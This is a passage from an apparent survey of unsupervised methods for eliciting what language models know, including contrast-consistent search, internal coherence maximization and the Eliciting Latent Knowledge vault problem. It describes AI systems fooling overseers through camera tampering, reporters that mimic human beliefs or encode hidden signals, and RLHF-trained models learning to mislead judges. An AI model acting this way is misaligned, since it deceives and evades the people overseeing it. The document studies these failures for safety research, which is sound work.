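Some researchers avoid the drawbacks of both weak and easy labels by using no labels. The supervisor supplies only questions, such as whether each of a thousand programs contains a backdoor, and an algorithm searches for answers that fit together the way true answers would. This removes one threat to the third premise, because the supervisor can't introduce errors through wrong labels. But the algorithm must distinguish truth from the model's other concepts with almost no help.

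### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both through the model and record its activations. These differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The main remaining difference within a pair should be that one text is true and the other false.

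They then train a probe that turns each text's activations into a probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training reduces

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

averaged over all pairs. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the other term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

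The trained probe sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate, which uses one bit of information from the answer key. They suggest that logical relations between statements could supply that bit instead.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 percent. CCS accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as accuracy from direct questioning did. Another test put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1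 to 83.8 percent.

The model seems to know more than its answers show, but two other results make this less certain. UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were correct, so its behavior may be due to the unfamiliar prompt rather than imitation of errors. CCS stayed accurate only when it read the part of the model that processes the question. When it read the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

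Burns and colleagues also found that CCS sometimes worked with a single pair of texts. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, did nearly as well as CCS, with an average accuracy of 70.1 percent. PCA finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and it uses no logical constraint. They took these results as a sign that truth is a salient feature of these models. PCA's performance also suggests that the logical constraint contributed little, and that CCS worked because truth was the most prominent difference left in the data.

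### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let *h* be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a consistency term of [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0 and a confidence term of min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, so it has the lowest possible loss.

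For "Are cats mammals?" this probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" it does the reverse. Both answers happen to be right, but the probe would also confidently affirm that cats are reptiles. A further theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe, there is another with exactly the same loss that gives any set of answers one likes. (This theorem uses a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

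The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. PCA and a clustering method then sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to chance, 50 percent. CCS sorted by the added word with some random starting values but not others.

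A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. The researchers introduced an expert called Alice and stated her opinion of each review, which they had chosen at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. In another version, instead of stating her opinion, the researchers wrote in the prompt that Alice dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies but did well on other subjects. PCA and clustering were more accurate there.

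A probe trained with correct labels did well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the label-free methods had picked up a more salient feature. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the Alice experiment may have detected only whether the opinion in the prompt matched the proposed answer, not what anyone believed. The effect was also weaker in a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times.

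Farquhar and colleagues expect further logical constraints to rule out "Banana" but not Alice's beliefs. Other people's beliefs can be coherent too, and representing them helps a model predict text from the internet. If a method finds a human evaluator's beliefs, it has produced a human simulator. Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short.

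In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS by grouping similar pairs of activations and removing each group's average, which is meant to strip out salient distractions. When Canavan and colleagues later applied this method to mathematics problems with a professor's opinion added, it did not appreciably improve on the original CCS.

### Internal coherence maximization

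*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximization (ICM), an algorithm that fine-tunes a base model on its own labels. ICM chooses the labels for different questions so that the model can predict each one from the others.

Let *D* be the set of examples with their current labels, where example *x*<sub>*i*</sub> has label *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. To score one label, the algorithm shows the model all the other labelled examples and records the probability it gives to that label. The mutual predictability of the whole set is

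*P*(*D*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *D* without example *i*),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The score is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises. Labelling everything "true" also follows a single rule, so the algorithm adds simple logical constraints, for instance that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. If *I*(*D*) counts the contradictions, the full score is

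*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

with the weight α usually starting at 50.

Trying every possible set of labels is out of the question, since 1,000 yes-or-no examples allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. ICM starts with about eight random labels and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to an example with a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
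3. Repair any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations for each contradictory pair and choosing the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount δ, keep it anyway with probability *e*<sup>−δ/*T*</sup>.

The last step allows the search to leave a poor set of labels even when any single change would lower the score. *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. The algorithm accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61 percent of the time at the first iteration and about 8 percent of the time by the sixtieth.

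### A case with four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the same goes for 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the model gives each label in a row the same probability when it sees the other three.

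| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rule behind them | Probability of each label | 50 × *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | more harmless | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | more harmful | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| false, true, true, false | none | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| true, true, true, true | always "true" | 0.98 | −4.0 | 4 | −8.0 |

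For the top row, *P*(*D*) is 4 × log 0.95 = −0.205, and multiplying by 50 gives −10.3. The mixed labels in the third row score badly because knowing three of them doesn't help the model predict the fourth. In the last row, two pairs contradict each other and the formula counts each pair twice, so *I*(*D*) is 4. With these numbers the useless "always true" labelling still gets the highest score, which is why the repair step matters. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions. Once the search repairs them, the labelling that follows harmlessness gets the highest score.

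The calculation favors "more harmless" over "more harmful" only because the model treats it as a more natural label for statements phrased like these, without any reference to what is actually harmless.

### Results against benchmark and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. On TruthfulQA, the model judged whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were correct. On GSM8K, it judged solutions to school mathematics problems, including the intermediate steps. On Alpaca, it decided which of two replies to a request was more helpful and harmless. They also had the model identify which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which models are much better than people. They used the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter base version for the other tasks.

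| Task | Prompt alone | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | ICM | Trained on benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (benchmark) |

ICM came within about one point of training on benchmark labels and beat the human labels on Alpaca. Each Alpaca training example had a label from one person, while the test used the majority view of four. Of the four tasks, the gender task is the closest to the situation the elicitation argument describes. The five people the researchers hired were right about 60 percent of the time on test examples and 53.8 percent on training examples, barely better than guessing, while the model reached almost 80 percent without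 their labels.

ICM's labels also worked better than correct labels to which the researchers had added random mistakes until both sets were equally accurate. By contrast, when the flawed labels come from a weaker model, random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. The likely reason for the difference is that ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway. They lower accuracy on those examples but don't obscure the task, while random mistakes make the rule behind the labels harder to recognise.

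### Assistants trained without human labels

ICM can also label the comparisons that developers use to train a reward model. In the first version of their work, Wen and colleagues used such a reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. A preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated this assistant's answers higher than those of an assistant trained with human labels.

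The later version used the Claude 4 Sonnet base model, whose production data was too long for the original algorithm. The researchers instead divided the examples into groups, trained the model on all but one group, had it relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for each group. The model judged 5,000 pairs of replies using a one-sentence test of whether one reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The resulting reward model guided reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes.

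On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The judge was the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the scores measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standard for good answers and don't establish that the assistant is aligned.

The reward models themselves differed more. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, by 6 percent on average for Claude 4 Sonnet, but training on 5,000 human labels beat ICM for that model. On two difficult test sets, one of chat comparisons and one of mathematics, most reward models were close to guessing, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues point out that a label-free method can't exceed what is already latent in the model. The human labels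 may have taught the model something new, or they may have drawn out a latent ability that ICM missed.

### Preferences the model would not guess

Wen and colleagues designed a task to make ICM fail, in which the right answers depended on one person's fondness for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and that poem was always the right choice. The only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and ICM could not detect the preference.

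The model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", so the first premise of the elicitation argument holds. But nothing directs it to that concept, and its own idea of a good poem is much more salient. The poetry lover could solve this by stating the preference in one sentence. People can likewise write "contains a backdoor" in the prompt, but whether those words select the right concept depends on what else the model associates with them. A mismatch would be harder to notice in the backdoor case, because labels that followed a human reviewer's beliefs would look sensible, whereas anyone who knew that the poetry lover liked the sun would immediately see that the poem labels were wrong.

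### Simpler methods with similar results

ICM's search may contribute less to its results than it seems to. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested several simpler methods on the same datasets. The simplest puts a few randomly labelled examples before the question. On Alpaca, one such example brought the model within a point of its score with correctly labelled examples. Four raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, compared with no examples.

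Random labels carry no information about which answers are correct, so they must help in some other way, such as by showing the model the format and kind of answer it should give. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels stopped at about 61 percent, compared with about 68 percent with correct labels. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as the labelled examples for the next, brought accuracy close to that of correct labels in two rounds. Another method removed contradictions from the model's first answers and fine-tuned on the result, which almost matched correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K.

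These results fit the second premise very well, since a model that needs only to see the format needs almost no information. They are weaker evidence for the third, because the model was already inclined to use the concept of truth or helpfulness on these tasks, and a method had no strong rival concept to avoid. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching a few thousand correct labels on such datasets is "not a very high bar". With more than ten times as much training data, correct labels added about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. The researchers did not run ICM on that much data.

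They also found problems with the ICM results. Using the published code and settings that Wen's team confirmed, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75 percent and then fall to about 46 percent before the algorithm labelled 256 examples. A user without the correct labels wouldn't know to stop at the peak. The original algorithm also needs computation that grows with the square of the number of examples, because it checks every new label against all the others. A stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts may have lowered some of the scores they compared ICM against.

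TruthfulQA had a more specific problem, because the consistency check used information from the answer key about which answers to a question had the same truth value. Suppose a question has five listed answers, all false. If the model recognises one as plainly false, the check leads it to label the other four false as well. TruthfulQA may also be easy in other ways. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a classifier using six superficial features of the answers, such as negation, reached 68.9 percent on a two-choice version of the benchmark without seeing the questions. Wen and colleagues used a different format, so this figure isn't directly comparable with their 90.9 percent, but a high score on TruthfulQA need not come from a concept of truth.

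### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods without labels work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model:

log₂ *P*(*a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

ICM optimises something similar to this, except that each answer depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The model could store a coherent set of answers in few bits, because each answer makes the next more predictable. Qiu and colleagues consider a learner that has a few correct labels and many unlabelled questions, and prefers answers that are easy to compress. They prove that this learner has the best worst-case guarantee when it measures compressibility with the distribution closest to the one that generates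 the right answers. They argue that the pretrained model is the best available approximation. Pretraining has therefore already put the supervision in the model.

By the same theory, a method that maximises coherence will fail when a set of verdicts containing mistakes is more coherent than the true set. Suppose that the true verdicts on a thousand programs have a coherence of −300 bits, and an ordinary reviewer's verdicts have a coherence of −280. The model then treats the reviewer's verdicts as 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable, so the method chooses them. A single label known to be correct, on a program where the two sets differ, would reverse the choice, but the reviewer gets those programs wrong. Pretraining on human text could easily produce this situation, because a widespread mistake appears in the text more often than its correction.

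### Stress tests with a competing feature

Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which another feature competes with truth. They used them to test CCS, PCA, bootstrapping, probes trained on easy labels and several other methods on Llama 3.1. They used bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, and left out methods that fine-tune the model, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

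In one test, the model was given two solutions to a mathematics problem and had to choose the correct one. When the researchers added a line in which a professor gave an answer matching one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

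The researchers also tested political leaning, a rival to factual correctness that, unlike the professor, occurs naturally. They used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with labels for correctness and political leaning that were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels followed political leaning, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception was a set of methods that combined many PCA probes.

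This result weakens the elicitation argument more than the failure on sun poems does, because the prompt named the right concept and most methods still found another. The prompt for the poems never mentioned the sun. Similarly, even when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Bootstrapping was the exception on that dataset. The main tests of salience used the 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger model might follow the prompt better.

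### Rare cases and questions without answers

Most benchmarks contain equal numbers of true and false examples, but most real programs have no backdoor. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of ten computer commands. They made 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sequences safe, and any others downloaded and ran a malicious file. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

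With 99 or 100 percent safe sequences, no label-free method exceeded 0.75. Probes trained only on easy labels, for statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because they could pick up features such as length instead of safety.

CCS's normalisation step helps explain why imbalance could hurt it. If every training sequence is safe, then every text that calls the commands suspicious is false, and every text that denies it is true. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Imbalance did not always hurt, however. On mathematics problems, CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when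 all were wrong, which surprised the researchers.

A good method would show low confidence on questions that have no right answer, or none that the model could know. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how society ought to be, and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. If mathematics scores have a variance of 9 and political scores a variance of 1, with equal averages, the share is 90 percent. Equal confidence on both kinds of question gives 50 percent. Every method stayed below 60 percent, including some that did well on the mathematics.

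Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, add that bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels were confident and coherent, which is what the method is designed to produce. A person asking a model about an unsettled research question could get the same sort of answer and mistake its confidence for knowledge.

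### Partial remedies and silent failures

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained a CCS probe on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones together, so that the hard examples would reveal the salient concepts and the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones. In the other, they combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some had found the truth even if the most salient direction was something else. They weighted the probes either by agreement with the rest or by accuracy on the easy dataset, and weighting by accuracy combined the two remedies.

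Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Combined PCA probes avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR but still picked up toxicity in the online comments. Easy labels can't exclude a rival feature that agrees with the truth on every easy example, and a vote among probes will favour the rival if most of them have found it.

Researchers could measure all of these failures because they had the correct answers. The methods are most useful where nobody has them, for example in detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could pass the standard benchmarks but fail in such a setting, with no sign of the failure until the consequences were catastrophic.

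A user can still check for a particular rival without knowing the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues proposed changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the labels. In the code review, the owner could add a statement that a senior engineer considers a program safe, then change "safe" to "dangerous". If the labels change too, the method is following the engineer's opinion. If they don't, the owner has ruled out that one influence. The check is much less useful against a belief that nearly every reviewer shares and the prompt doesn't state, because the owner may share it too and never think to test for it.

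## When no one can check the answer

The owner of the million-line program can test whether an engineer's stated opinion sways the model, because they can see the opinion. The problem is harder when the model knows something that people can neither observe nor label correctly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report such knowledge, and they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure.

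### The guarded diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and people watch the room through a camera. The system's central part is a predictor, a model that predicts the footage that would follow a proposed sequence of actions, given the footage so far. The system searches through many sequences, people rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence with the best rating. Most sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by how the predicted footage looks.

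Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the room in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect, so people would approve the plan. But to predict the footage, the predictor has to work out what happens to the camera, so its computation must contain information about the tampering. Extra cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues also don't want the owner to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own system.

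"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in words, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is truthful, people could reject the bad plan without understanding the trick. The obvious way to train a truthful reporter is on situations people understand. For instance, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering it attempts is easy to spot. Developers would then hope the answers stay truthful when a stronger system runs the vault.

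### Two reporters that give the same answers

To find out how this training could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have one variable for every position in the room, recording what is there. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

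A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's positions and sets the human variable to match. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions to predict what a person would conclude, and outputs that conclusion. If a thief has put a picture in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions and people answer all of them correctly. Both reporters match every answer, so the data favour neither. Now suppose people get 20 of the questions wrong because the tampering was subtler than they realised. The simulator makes the same 20 mistakes and still matches all 1,000 answers, while the translator matches 980. A learner that chose the translator would also have to record which 20 labels it disagrees with, which takes about 138 bits. An ideal learner that weighs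 fit against simplicity would therefore choose the translator only if it were at least 138 bits simpler to describe than the simulator. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, it would have to be about 1,400 bits simpler, so collecting more labels of the same quality favours the simulator even more.

Christiano and colleagues mostly leave labeling errors aside, because the problem that worries them arises even with perfect labels. Different reporters can fit those labels equally well, so the outcome depends entirely on which one the training procedure happens to find first.

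### What "worst case" means

They run their research as a game. One player, the builder, proposes a way to train the reporter. The other, the breaker, describes a situation in which the training would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be possible and free of contradictions. To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to do better. The builder's method may use only a little more computation than training the system without a truthful reporter, because if it needed far more, developers who used it would lose out to those who didn't.

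This standard is deliberately stricter than engineers normally apply. Christiano and colleagues adopt it because they fear that methods that work on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent new ones. It also lets them work quickly, because testing an idea on paper is much faster than running an experiment. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

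### Better training data

Trainers can break the tie by finding questions that they can answer correctly but the simulator gets wrong. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that copied the observer would be wrong. Researchers use the same method when they plant backdoors to test probes.

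The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter answers every question of this kind correctly, but it still fails when a superhuman system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants could teach people such facts, but this might take too much computation. Training a model to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why it folds that way, so the system that runs the vault could know things that its owners lack the computation to have explained. The bad reporter would then simulate the best-informed human that the available computation could produce. Another proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. This could also fail, because the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

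### Penalties for the human simulator

If the two reporters give identical answers in training, developers have to look at how each one produces them. One idea is to penalise complexity, because the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary for a few concepts. If the human model took 10 million bits to describe and the dictionary 1 million, for example, the penalty would select the translator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If a larger predictor reasons about atoms or physical fields, the dictionary has to use those to define molecules, then solid objects and finally diamonds. It might then take 50 million bits while the simulator still takes 10 million, so the penalty would select the simulator.

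A penalty on computing time works better. The simulator must work through human reasoning for each question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and this advantage might grow as systems get larger. The advantage disappears if the training questions need little reasoning. Hard questions help only if the translator can answer them with less computation than the simulator, and neither could decrypt an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some cleverly chosen set of questions would make this approach work.

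The reporters also read different parts of the predictor. The simulator needs the finished footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use facts that the predictor established earlier. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using late results. This penalty can fail if a robber first makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond, and then steals it only if nobody will notice. The tampering determines what people will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen, so a reporter rewarded for answering early could stop at that point and say that the diamond is safe.

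Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. This would target simulators, which work with any predictor that outputs footage, and spare translators, which fit only one predictor, much as a dictionary fits only one language. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense otherwise. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation built from a few physical laws would.

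Finally, people could compare answers across situations. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but only one leaves a visible trace. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the case with the trace, a person might suspect that it reports only what people can see. To pass such checks, a bad reporter would need a false account that stays consistent across cases. Christiano and colleagues suspect that one always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would reveal the truth. They are much less sure that finding it would take less computation than answering honestly, and they call their argument on this point far from conclusive.

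### What the prize competition added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, invited the public to submit solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Each winning proposal survived all the counterexamples already published, and the organisers then looked for new ones.

The most popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers about hidden events should help more than answers that only restate what a person could infer from the footage. But a reporter could also help by sending hidden signals. It could encode them in its choice of words, which developers can prevent by allowing only "yes" and "no". Even then, it could encode them in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open, such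 as whether someone tampered with the camera. Twenty such questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of answers, and the reporter could choose the combination most useful to the other AI, whether or not the answers are true.

Sam Marks proposed requiring continuity, so that a reporter gives similar answers about similar events. For example, a thief might raise the false screen in one second, then half a second in the next robbery, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of film. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and a translator describes them in almost the same way. A simulator reports the theft nine times and then suddenly reports that all is well, so developers could penalise sudden changes. But it is hard to measure how similar two events are in the predictor's representation of them. If the predictor stores its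 knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters what is stored but reverses its meaning, so the translator may be the one whose answers change suddenly.

Other entrants proposed limiting what the reporter sees. One option is to let it read only a small, fixed part of the predictor, but the information needed for a given question may not stay in one place. Another is to compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the footage. The breaker replies that the most compact summary might itself summarize human beliefs. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that any system could compute such a summary, and says that both this reply and the one about hidden signals rest on additional pessimistic assumptions.

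None of the proposals meets the worst-case standard, but together they narrow the circumstances in which training would produce a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favours the translator. By the end of their report, they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones.

### Reasons to expect the truth anyway

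Optimists can reply that training will find the translator without special help. The predictor already has to work out what is going on, and Christiano and colleagues agree that putting this into words looks like the most natural way to answer questions. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, so Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a model with strong prior concepts may correct its trainers' errors, because the intended concept explains the labels more simply than the errors do. They cite Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong results in support.

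This reply probably works against scattered errors. Against predictable ones, it is weaker for a language model than for the vault's reporter. The reporter has to build a model of human reasoning from nothing, which could take millions of bits. A language model acquired one in pretraining, so later training only has to select it, and selecting one concept among a million takes about 20 bits. Even if selecting the truth took no bits, three mistakes in 1,000 labels would cancel its advantage, because specifying which three labels are wrong takes about 27 bits. This calculation assumes that the model can predict the mistakes exactly and that training behaves like an ideal learner. Neither is quite true in practice, and stopping training early could preserve some of the truth's advantage. Still, a supervisor who relied on simplicity alone would need nearly perfect labels. Harris and colleagues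 also expect models to learn systematic errors, such as flattery of the user.

A second reply is that a language model already has an honest way of answering. The vault's reporter starts with no knowledge of language, while a pretrained model has been trained on countless sincere explanations by textbook authors, witnesses and engineers. Developers would only need to get it to keep answering that way. The censored Chinese models became more truthful after training on general examples of honesty, which is some evidence for this.

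Imitating an honest person can produce a human simulator exactly where the model knows more than any person does, because honest people say what they believe, and they base their beliefs on evidence that people can see. A sincere guard who watched the doctored footage would say that the diamond was safe. An optimist could reasonably reply that pretraining text includes specialists explaining things to people who know much less, so a model could learn the more general rule that an honest speaker reports what that speaker knows. The model would then have to apply this rule to itself, even though it has knowledge that no one in the text had. The censored models can't show whether this happens, because people already knew the censored information.

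The last reply is that nobody needs a worst-case solution. A predictor that reasons entirely in terms of atoms is very different from any existing language model, and developers could combine several imperfect methods that fail in different circumstances. Alternatively, they could follow Leike's plan and solve the problem for later systems by using earlier ones whose work people can still understand. Christiano and colleagues describe both hopes fairly, and say theoretical work would help with either by showing what to watch for.

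Good average accuracy can be enough for a reporter that people consult occasionally, but it gives much less assurance about one that guides a search. Suppose the reporter wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An owner who asks about a few dozen plans is very unlikely to be misled. But if the system searches through a million harmful plans, the reporter will approve about 100 of them, and if those look better than the plans that really succeed, the search will choose one of them.

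### Training against judges who make mistakes

Experiments have shown some of this pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these judges, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

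Probing had worked on models that researchers deliberately built to deceive, but it did not work on these models, which nobody had intended to make deceptive. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can widen the gap between what is true and what a hurried reviewer believes. It doesn't show that the models knew the right answers, because flat accuracy is equally consistent with their not knowing.

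Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had built a small version of the vault problem a year earlier, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each of their four text datasets describes situations along with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and one dataset is modelled on the guarded diamond. A language model learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to take the cases where every measurement indicates success and separate real successes from those in which something interfered with the measurements. The best methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the highest possible score. The researchers could measure that shortfall because they had written the situations and knew the answers, whereas outside the laboratory no one would notice when such a method failed.

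### Telling the model who is judging

In evaluation-conditioned training, a method from August 2026, developers accept the judges' faults and describe them to the model. They label each training example with how reliable its feedback is. When the model goes into use, they give it a label describing a better judge than any used in training. For the code review, the training label might describe a reviewer who misses backdoors spread over several files, and the final label might describe one who misses nothing.

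Harris and colleagues first tried this on political articles. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on articles labelled as having a progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. An automatic grader rated 64.8 percent of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without labels and 49.4 percent for one trained with shuffled labels, so the content of the labels mattered. But the original model scored 82.0 percent on the same instruction before fine-tuning, so the labels prevented only some of the damage from the biased data. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicative only.

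Their other experiment comes closer to the problem of latent knowledge. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to say whether it is correct. A number *s*, the judge's suggestibility, determines how much the model earns by agreeing:

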